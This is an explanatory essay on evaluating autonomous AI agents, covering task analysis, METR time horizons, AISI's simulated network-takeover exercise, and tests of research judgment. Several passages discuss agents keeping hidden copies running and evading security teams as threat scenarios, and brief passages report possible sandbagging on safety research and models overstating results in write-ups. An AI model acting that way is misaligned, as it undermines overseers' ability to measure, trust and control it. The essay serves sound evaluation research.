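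A developer that relies on people to stop a dangerous agent faces the same difficulties. It might use a short exercise to test whether staff can recognise sabotage, and separately test whether they can shut the agent down. Staff could score well on both tests and still miss a harmful action after approving thousands of harmless ones, so an evaluator who relied on those scores would understate the danger.

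Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that deciding "who does what" from a list does not work, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and an AI agent can do the tasks that fill 30 of them. Subtracting those hours leaves 10, which suggests the researcher could work four times as fast. But if instructing the agent and checking its results takes 12 hours, the researcher needs 22 hours and works only about 1.8 times as fast. In this example, relying on the substitution myth would lead us to overestimate how quickly AI could accelerate AI research.

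Estimating progress by speeding up the old tasks one at a time can also give a figure that is too low. Once experiments need little human time, a researcher might run twenty at once instead of choosing one carefully.

The time saved by automating a task doesn't measure how much new work the automation creates. The MABA-MABA lists may well still be a reasonable approximation of which tasks suit machines, as their defenders believe, since a computer will be better than a person at long division however the work around it changes.

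### What it takes to work together

Dekker and Woods thought designers should ask how people and machines can get along. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, set out what this would require. They define joint activity as work in which the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and staple them together are working in parallel, which demands much less of them.

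Joint activity has three basic requirements. The parties must be able to predict one another's actions. They must have common ground, the relevant knowledge and assumptions they share, and keep checking and repairing it. And each must be able to redirect the others when conditions change.

A flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami shows how common ground can fail. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms and arranged a new route with the captain and an air traffic control centre. The next centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controller knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other flights, thought the matter was settled. The aircraft circled behind the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew had to fly through them. Each person acted reasonably given what they knew, and testing their duties separately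 might have revealed nothing wrong.

Automation can cause the same kind of failure. In one simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, pilots entered a change of runway into the flight computer, which then deleted the altitude limits they had entered earlier, though the limits still applied. The pilots could enter instructions and the computer could follow them, but only two of the 18 experienced pilots stayed within the limits. Four never noticed or understood what had happened, and the other 12 realised too late.

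Klein and colleagues used such cases to derive six requirements for a machine to work as a member of a team. The table applies them to a group of agents that share the job of keeping copies running.

| Requirement | What could go wrong in a group of agents |
|---|---|
| Commit to the joint work and warn others before leaving it | One agent abandons a copy, and the rest think it is still looking after it |
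| Be predictable, and interpret others' signals | Two agents try to repair the same fault and undo each other's changes |
| Negotiate goals when conditions change | One keeps saving money after the others have agreed to spend it on backups |
| Mark the start and end of shared steps | One deletes the old copy before another has finished installing the new one |
| Direct attention to what matters | A warning disappears among hundreds of routine messages |
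| Keep the cost of coordinating low | The agents spend more time reporting than working |

An evaluator who tests the agents separately will miss all six failures and overstate what the group could do. If the group also has to stay hidden, coordinating carries another risk, because a security team might find any message the agents send.

A group can also do more than its members can alone, for example when one agent catches another's mistakes. Lintern's *Analysis of Cognitive Work for Large-Scale Socio-Technical Systems* (2009) treats a large organisation as a thinking system in its own right, which works through what people do individually and together. Scores for single agents could understate the danger of such a group.

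Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully meet the first requirement, and they compared the best they could imagine to a young child on a team. Language-model agents have since removed one obstacle, because they can explain themselves and ask questions in ordinary language. Evaluators have to test whether the agents do so at the right moment.

### More than one kind of autonomy

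Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that the word "autonomy" covers at least two things, though evaluators often place an AI system on a single scale. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do more by themselves than their operators allowed, because a mistake would have been so expensive.

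One agent might be able to run a network of servers for months but act only when told to, while another might often fail but start projects nobody asked for. It isn't clear which is more autonomous. The first would be more useful to a criminal, but the second might cause more accidents inside a company. A scale based on how much work an agent can complete would rank the second as safer, and could understate the risk of those accidents.

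A time horizon mostly measures self-sufficiency. It is useful for comparing models and tracking their progress. But a long horizon is weak evidence that an agent would pursue a harmful goal of its own, and treating it as strong evidence would overstate the danger.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that autonomy depends on the work and the situation. A thermostat needs no supervision in a living room, but it might fail outdoors in Antarctica. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force, which recommended that the Defense Department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. One reason was that a mission includes many functions, often running at the same time, and the split between people and computers may differ for each. An evaluator who reports that an agent is "highly autonomous" should therefore specify the job, the tools and the amount of human help.

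### The case for keeping task analysis

Defenders of hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into subgoals and adds plans, think much of this criticism applies only to cruder lists. The method starts from goals, so it allows different ways of reaching them, and Annett points out that to write the plans, analysts already have to consider what a worker needs to know. Neville Stanton, another ergonomist, noted in a 2006 review that researchers had gone on to use the method for much more than training, including predicting errors and designing controls.

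Annett and his colleagues also extended the method to teams. They analysed a warship's anti-submarine team, which must look for new threats while responding to known ones. When the sonar operator detects a possible submarine, the team checks whether it is a known rock, wreck or pipeline. One officer plots the position on a chart, others check the same bearing by radar and by eye, and everyone reports back. For each operation, the analysis lists the goal, a way to measure success and the teamwork involved. Instructors could use it to score teams. Evaluators could describe a group of AI agents in the same way to test whether information reaches the agent that needs it.

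Vicente considered some form of task analysis indispensable in complex work, but he objected to relying on it alone. Researchers who applied both methods to planning software for military helicopter missions got very different but complementary results, and a comparison for the design of control displays reached a similar conclusion. The balance varies with the work, though. In a study of engineers reviewing three-dimensional models of oil platforms, hierarchical task analysis did not produce a clear, shared picture of the job.

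Cognitive work analysis also has serious drawbacks. Naikar and colleagues wrote that the method took even experts a lot of time and effort, and that people mostly learned it by working with someone who already knew it. Rasmussen and Vicente seemed to disagree about whether the first phase of the analysis should include what workers do. The best experimental support comes from its use in designing displays for complex machinery. Naikar acknowledged in 2011 that applications to team design and training had influenced industry but lacked empirical evaluation.

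Some evidence suggests that different analysts produce similar work domain models. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, compared independently developed models of two military command centres. The similarities suggested that the method could capture fundamental features of such work, although analysts can produce similar models that omit the same features.

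An evaluator with limited time would probably do better to start with hierarchical task analysis, provided the analysis includes the plans and exceptions. Work domain analysis takes more effort, and is most worthwhile when a developer wants to call a system safe because it failed at one activity.

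## Testing whether AI agents can put the parts together

Evaluators can find out whether a particular agent can make the activities in a job fit together by giving it an end-to-end test, in which it has to do the whole job without anyone handing it intermediate results. They can't learn this from a description of the job, however good it is. They can then compare the agent's performance with what they expected from its scores on separate activities, to see whether those scores overstated or understated the danger.

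### From single hacking tasks to a whole attack

Cyber security allows an unusually direct comparison because AISI tests models on both individual tasks and whole attacks. Capture-the-flag tasks require the agent to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, while end-to-end exercises require it to attack an entire simulated network. One such exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over.

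In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

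An evaluator who took 73% as the chance of completing the whole attack would have overstated the danger more than twofold. Treating 73% as the independent chance of completing each of the 32 steps would have been a much worse mistake, because it implies that the model would finish only about once in 24,000 attempts. Finishing 30% of the time would take a success rate of about 96% per step. Most steps in the exercise are probably easier than an expert-level challenge, and the model can retry a step when it fails.

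The exercise makes agents look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company, because nobody defends the simulated network and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A low token limit makes agents look less dangerous. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, models completed up to 59% more steps. Developers have also released stronger models since April.

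### How METR measures the time horizon

Few jobs have a ready-made simulation like this one, so evaluators more often compare short tasks with long ones. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and times them on the same tasks it gives to agents. Each task comes with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. One of the shortest is to pick a particular kind of file from a list of four, which takes three seconds. One of the longer ones is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

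METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, for example, the length is two hours. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people made more than 800 timed attempts, which lasted 2,529 hours in total. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

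P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In that paper, agents' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with a five-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

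A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance at a particular five-hour task may be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% figure therefore understates the danger if a dangerous job resembles the tasks at which an agent always succeeds, but if the job resembles those at which it always fails, the agent may not succeed even in a hundred attempts.

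The longest horizon in METR's original paper was 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has sped up since that paper. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks and few of them were very long. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

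On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that the leading models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment.

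### Why length is only an indirect measure of integration

METR's long tasks usually require some integration, because METR avoids tasks that are just several short ones in a row. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

But tasks also take people longer for reasons unrelated to integration. Someone might spend six hours learning an unfamiliar programming language and two hours using it. An agent that already knows the language only has to do the two-hour part, yet the task still counts as eight hours. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator may conclude that it can integrate eight hours of work, and so overstate the danger.

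Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks to examine how closely the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI systems. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for the systems than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

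Leading systems passed the flat stretch long ago, so their estimates changed little. The finding matters because longer tasks may have flat or steep stretches too. If difficulty hardly rises between a day and a week, a model could move from one to the other without getting much better at integration, and the jump in its horizon would overstate how much more dangerous it had become. If difficulty rises steeply there, the same jump would understate it. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, so they can't show how difficulty changes at the lengths METR added in November.

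In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another but may not show how much better. A small rise in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) score could correspond to a large rise in real ability, or to hardly any. On this view, evaluators can rank agents by time horizon but shouldn't infer that an agent with twice the horizon is twice as close to a danger threshold.

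*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The paper treats the resulting horizons as useful summaries that depend on the puzzles and on the people who supplied the times. The curve is a convenient fit to the results, but it does not explain why a model fails. An agent that loses track of its work could have the same horizon as one that lacks a piece of knowledge.

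The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. METR also leaves out failed attempts, although people failed almost half of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks in the original paper. These attempts contain useful information, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out understates the danger. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes the trend much more reliable than any single horizon.

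### What METR's tasks leave out

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, published for METR a list of the time horizon's limits. The most important here is that all the tasks were self-contained. People who spend months on a project usually have to work with others, but none of METR's tasks involved a conversation with a person. Kwa pointed out that it would therefore be unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works completely alone.

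METR's contractors and the agents also had little context, so they were more like new employees than people who had spent years on a project. In the running example, the agent would gradually accumulate passwords, promises to customers and half-finished repairs. A test that starts afresh each time doesn't show whether the agent could manage them all after six months, so a long time horizon may overstate the danger.

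Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found in 2025 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Those models are old now, but one weak skill can still make an agent fail a whole task. For example, an agent that can complete a week-long software project can get stuck on a web form it can't read.

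Kwa warned against assuming that people can delegate any task shorter than the 50% horizon. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to notice. Such high reliability is hard to measure. He estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

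AI companies may also train their models on tasks very similar to the tests. Any task that a program can grade can be used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. To avoid overstating agents' ability, test designers must therefore make their tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, and Kwa doubted that this was easy.

### Messy tasks

For the 2025 paper, METR also examined 16 features that make work "messy". Some describe the agent's surroundings, such as conditions that change while it works, limited resources, and mistakes that can't be undone. Others concern what the agent knows about its goal, such as whether anyone has told it how they will judge the result or given it a way to check its own work. The list also includes looking for missing information, dealing with something new, and coordinating with others in real time.

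Each feature adds one point to a task's messiness score. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, so their success rates on clean tasks overstated how well they would do in messier conditions. But their success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, and METR found no sign of a plateau.

This is fairly good evidence that progress on clean tasks carries over to moderately messy ones. It is weaker evidence about very messy work, because no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Hiding from a security team would also score high, since the surroundings change, mistakes can be permanent, and nobody tells the agent whether it has been noticed.

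METR also read 63 failed runs by two older models to see what went wrong. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures. The newer o1 did this in only two of its 32 failures, and more often gave up too early. The samples are small and o1 was failing harder tasks, but the results suggest that part of the growth in horizons came from better recovery from mistakes, which is a form of integration.

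### When a person grades the work

A program can usually check only part of what a good result requires. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that none of it was ready for the projects to accept. The main function often worked, but the model had left out tests or documentation, or had written code that would be hard for others to maintain.

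In March 2026, METR reported a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. People who maintained the projects reviewed code that agents had written over roughly the previous two years. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for how strict the reviewers were.

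Both studies used models that are now out of date, so the size of the gap has probably changed, but the reason for it is still relevant to dangerous autonomy. A program that steals a file once doesn't have to be tidy, so the automatic grade may be a good guide to that danger. But an agent that has to keep a network of copies running for a year will repeatedly have to repair and extend its own code, so a passing automatic grade would overstate its chance of success.

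The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, video animation and computer games, and took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. Each agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's work.

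At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. That score is more than a year old and is weak evidence about today's agents. It also measured more than integration, because many projects required agents to see or hear the result. An agent that can't see that a chair leg passes through the floor will fail however well it organises its work.

More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that scored highest on its index of general ability. This result doesn't rule out much, because an agent that falls short of an employer's standard could still do most of the work well and be good enough to cause harm.

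### How agents do on real research tasks

AI companies can observe agents on a much larger scale, because their own staff use them every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described the tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier decided whether each attempt had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks.

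However, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Counting all these successes as autonomous would overstate the danger, but some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, for example if a researcher changed their mind or got impatient.

OpenAI also left out attempts whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 attempts succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear group tends to contain more work that is hard to grade, which agents are probably worse at, so the true rate may well be below 50%.

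In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The results depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). An agent that can usually monitor an experiment may therefore still fail to build the software the experiment needs.

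Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Agents might have completed some of those changes alone, since a single sentence of guidance may count as steering, and a company may want a person involved even when the agent could manage. But the figure shows that the share of code an AI system writes can greatly overstate how much of the work it does independently.

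The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September that people will keep the work between tasks. Anyone who understands a piece of work well enough to specify it can hand it to an agent, but someone still has to decide what to specify and connect the results. OpenAI's data fit this so far, since high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents produced. That could reflect what researchers choose to delegate as much as what agents can do.

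### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that benchmarks imply agents can handle with the task lengths at which agents succeeded inside OpenAI and Google. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

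He also estimated that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The ratio depends heavily on how well the models are matched. The higher figure, 133, compares the best model anywhere with whatever OpenAI's staff were using, so it partly measures how far one model was ahead of another. Anthropic has published less data of this kind, and its staff may get better results if its models are well ahead. The lower figure, 33, avoids most of this problem but still relies on converting a general index into a time horizon. A model can raise its index score by getting better at maths or science questions without improving at long software projects.

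The estimates also depend on whose time they describe. When METR gave tasks from its own software to outside contractors and to the software's maintainers, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time needed by a researcher familiar with the project, a 12-minute task might take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold.

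Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. METR tries to give agents only tasks that can be done, but a researcher may ask for a speed-up that no program could achieve, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To reach an observed success rate of 80%, an agent must then succeed at 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. With METR's curve and a β of 0.86, its 94% horizon is only a fifth as long as its 80% horizon. The impossible tasks would therefore make its measured 80% horizon five times shorter, but its measured 50% horizon only about a third shorter.

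In OpenAI's results, agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, but Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of the 50% horizon, compared with about a fifth in METR's original data. Impossible tasks and the mixture of types of work could each explain some of the difference. If agents fail most inference coding tasks however short they are, the overall success rate is unlikely to reach 80% at any task length.

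The choice of tasks can bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers are unlikely to delegate work they expect an agent to ruin, so the success rate on delegated tasks probably overstates how agents would do on all research. But researchers may also do the simplest tasks themselves because explaining them would take longer, leaving agents with harder ones. Human interventions raise the real-work figures above what agents would achieve alone, so correcting for them would widen Naam's gap.

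### How large the gap is, and whether it is closing

Naam's ratio would be smaller at a lower success rate, which is what matters for jobs that an agent can attempt many times, such as guessing passwords. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes on real work and a ratio of 33 imply an 80% horizon of about six and a half hours on benchmarks. If the 50% benchmark horizon is five times as long, as in METR's original data, it is about 33 hours, roughly 15 times the figure of a little over two hours from OpenAI's real work. The contractors' slower times could explain all of this difference or only a third of it. So benchmarks probably exaggerate the length of tasks that agents can do in ordinary research inside an AI company, but nobody has shown convincingly that they exaggerate it thirtyfold.

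Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend. But the data may understate the agents' progress, because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI saw its staff delegate more complex tasks over the year. If a researcher once delegated only routine three-hour tasks but now also delegates awkward ones, the success rate for three-hour tasks could stay the same while the agents get much better.

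Agents can close even a large gap quickly. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would close it in about 18 months. An evaluator who relied on the gap to argue that a system was safe would have to reconsider well before then. But this calculation assumes that the real-work horizon grows as fast as METR's, which Naam disputes.

Simulated cyberattacks are the clearest case of rapid progress on a whole job. Models released less than two years apart went from completing fewer than two of 32 steps to sometimes completing all of them. Agents also improved as quickly on METR's moderately messy tasks as on cleaner ones. The evidence of progress on research inside AI companies is much less clear, because the tasks change along with the agents. A company could remove that uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of past research tasks, with their original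 files and instructions, and having each new model attempt them without human help.

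## Testing judgment and coordination

If evaluators gave every new model the same sample of past research tasks, someone would still have to decide which results were good. Anyone can check whether a program has become faster by timing it, but there is no such check for whether a research question deserved a year's work or whether three failed experiments justify dropping an idea.

### Grading without an answer key

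An evaluator testing judgment needs a substitute for the right answer, and expert opinion is the obvious candidate. In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982, experts in a field independently rate creative work. If their ratings agree, the evaluator can use them as the grade.

Another option is to score a model's judgment against later outcomes. *DesignTaste* (2026) describes a test by Pan and colleagues in which a model chooses what to do at decision points from engineering and research tasks, without being told how things turned out. In *TastyBench* (2025), models read summaries of papers and predicted which would collect citations faster. They did badly, but the project's researchers suspected that citation speed was a poor measure of quality. A mediocre paper in a crowded field can collect citations faster than a good one in a small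 field.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the ideas that models propose with the papers that researchers later released. A model gets no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued, which could make its judgment look worse than it is. As a check, experts rated some of the ideas without knowing where they came from. They rated AI proposals that matched no human paper as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that matched no AI proposal. But the human ideas had an advantage because researchers had already carried them out.

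### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good AI safety proposal from a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the higher-scored one.

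The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The other models scored near chance. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original rater agreed with that rater 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

How much of the shortfall comes from the researchers' own disagreements? Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

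agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, which implies that each researcher picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match a researcher's choice only 62% of the time, so the test could hardly distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one. At 77% agreement, the researchers' accuracy is about 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% means that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. Noise in the labels makes Fable 5 look slightly worse than it is, but it doesn't explain the gap between 64% and 87%. The calculation assumes that researchers make independent mistakes. If they share biases, the test partly measures whether a model shares them too.

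Some of the failures had little to do with research. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a score of roughly 25% on the other 18, where guessing would have scored 50%. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, models improved by 17 percentage points.

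A similar misunderstanding might explain how a model as strong as Astra could do worse than chance. Astra might also have been sandbagging, which means doing worse on purpose. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned users to look out for this. A model that sandbagged on safety research would look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was.

The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models also had little time to think, and they had no discussion. Fable 5's result rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so 60% may not be its limit.

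### Designing tests and weighing arguments

Kinniment and colleagues published two tests of judgment alongside METR's new time horizons in November. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

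METR (2026) used a test called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The test compares a model's assessment of an argument with experts' ratings of it. Such arguments have no agreed answers, so the scores again depend on experts.

Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Perhaps a design can clear the bar and still be useless because the bar marks competent work, while professional evaluation designers find a design useful only if it contains something they hadn't thought of. In that case, an evaluator who recorded only the number of useful designs would record zero both times and miss a year of progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

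Strong results on engineering tasks can hide poor judgment. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

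### Research from start to finish

A research project requires many judgments in a row, and a bad one early on can make the rest pointless. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The agent wrote its own paper, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded it.

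Two groups that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took part. One was studying the personas that language models adopt, and the other wanted to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

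Both authors thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been looking for could not exist. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

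The agents could also ask another AI agent to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed fatal objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. If an evaluator had tested criticising a paper and revising a paper as separate tasks, the agents might have passed both, and their scores would have overstated what they could do with a whole project.

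Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Some of the core team had already argued that runaway self-improvement by AI systems is unlikely soon, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the results. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check.

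They also asked twelve colleagues for predictions beforehand. The median colleague gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who made predictions about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software. It made many of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days instead of leaving some unspent. Developers have since released stronger models.

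In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. An evaluator can measure how much a training method helps, so the test didn't depend on anyone's taste. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

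Fable 5's 2% score may be misleadingly low. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. An evaluator who used the score to judge what the company's unrestricted models can do might understate the danger.

### Ideas that a proof can settle

AI systems can have important new ideas despite these results. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Computer scientists had sought a form of this algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed the three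 researchers' statement that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, the same model that did worse than chance on TASTE.

Mathematicians need judgment to decide which of many approaches to pursue, and these models either had it or made up for lacking it by trying a great many. But people had decided long ago that the problems were worth solving, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. OpenAI had a computer-checkable version of its proof within a day of finding it. A researcher who chooses the wrong safety project may not find out for a year, and may never be sure.

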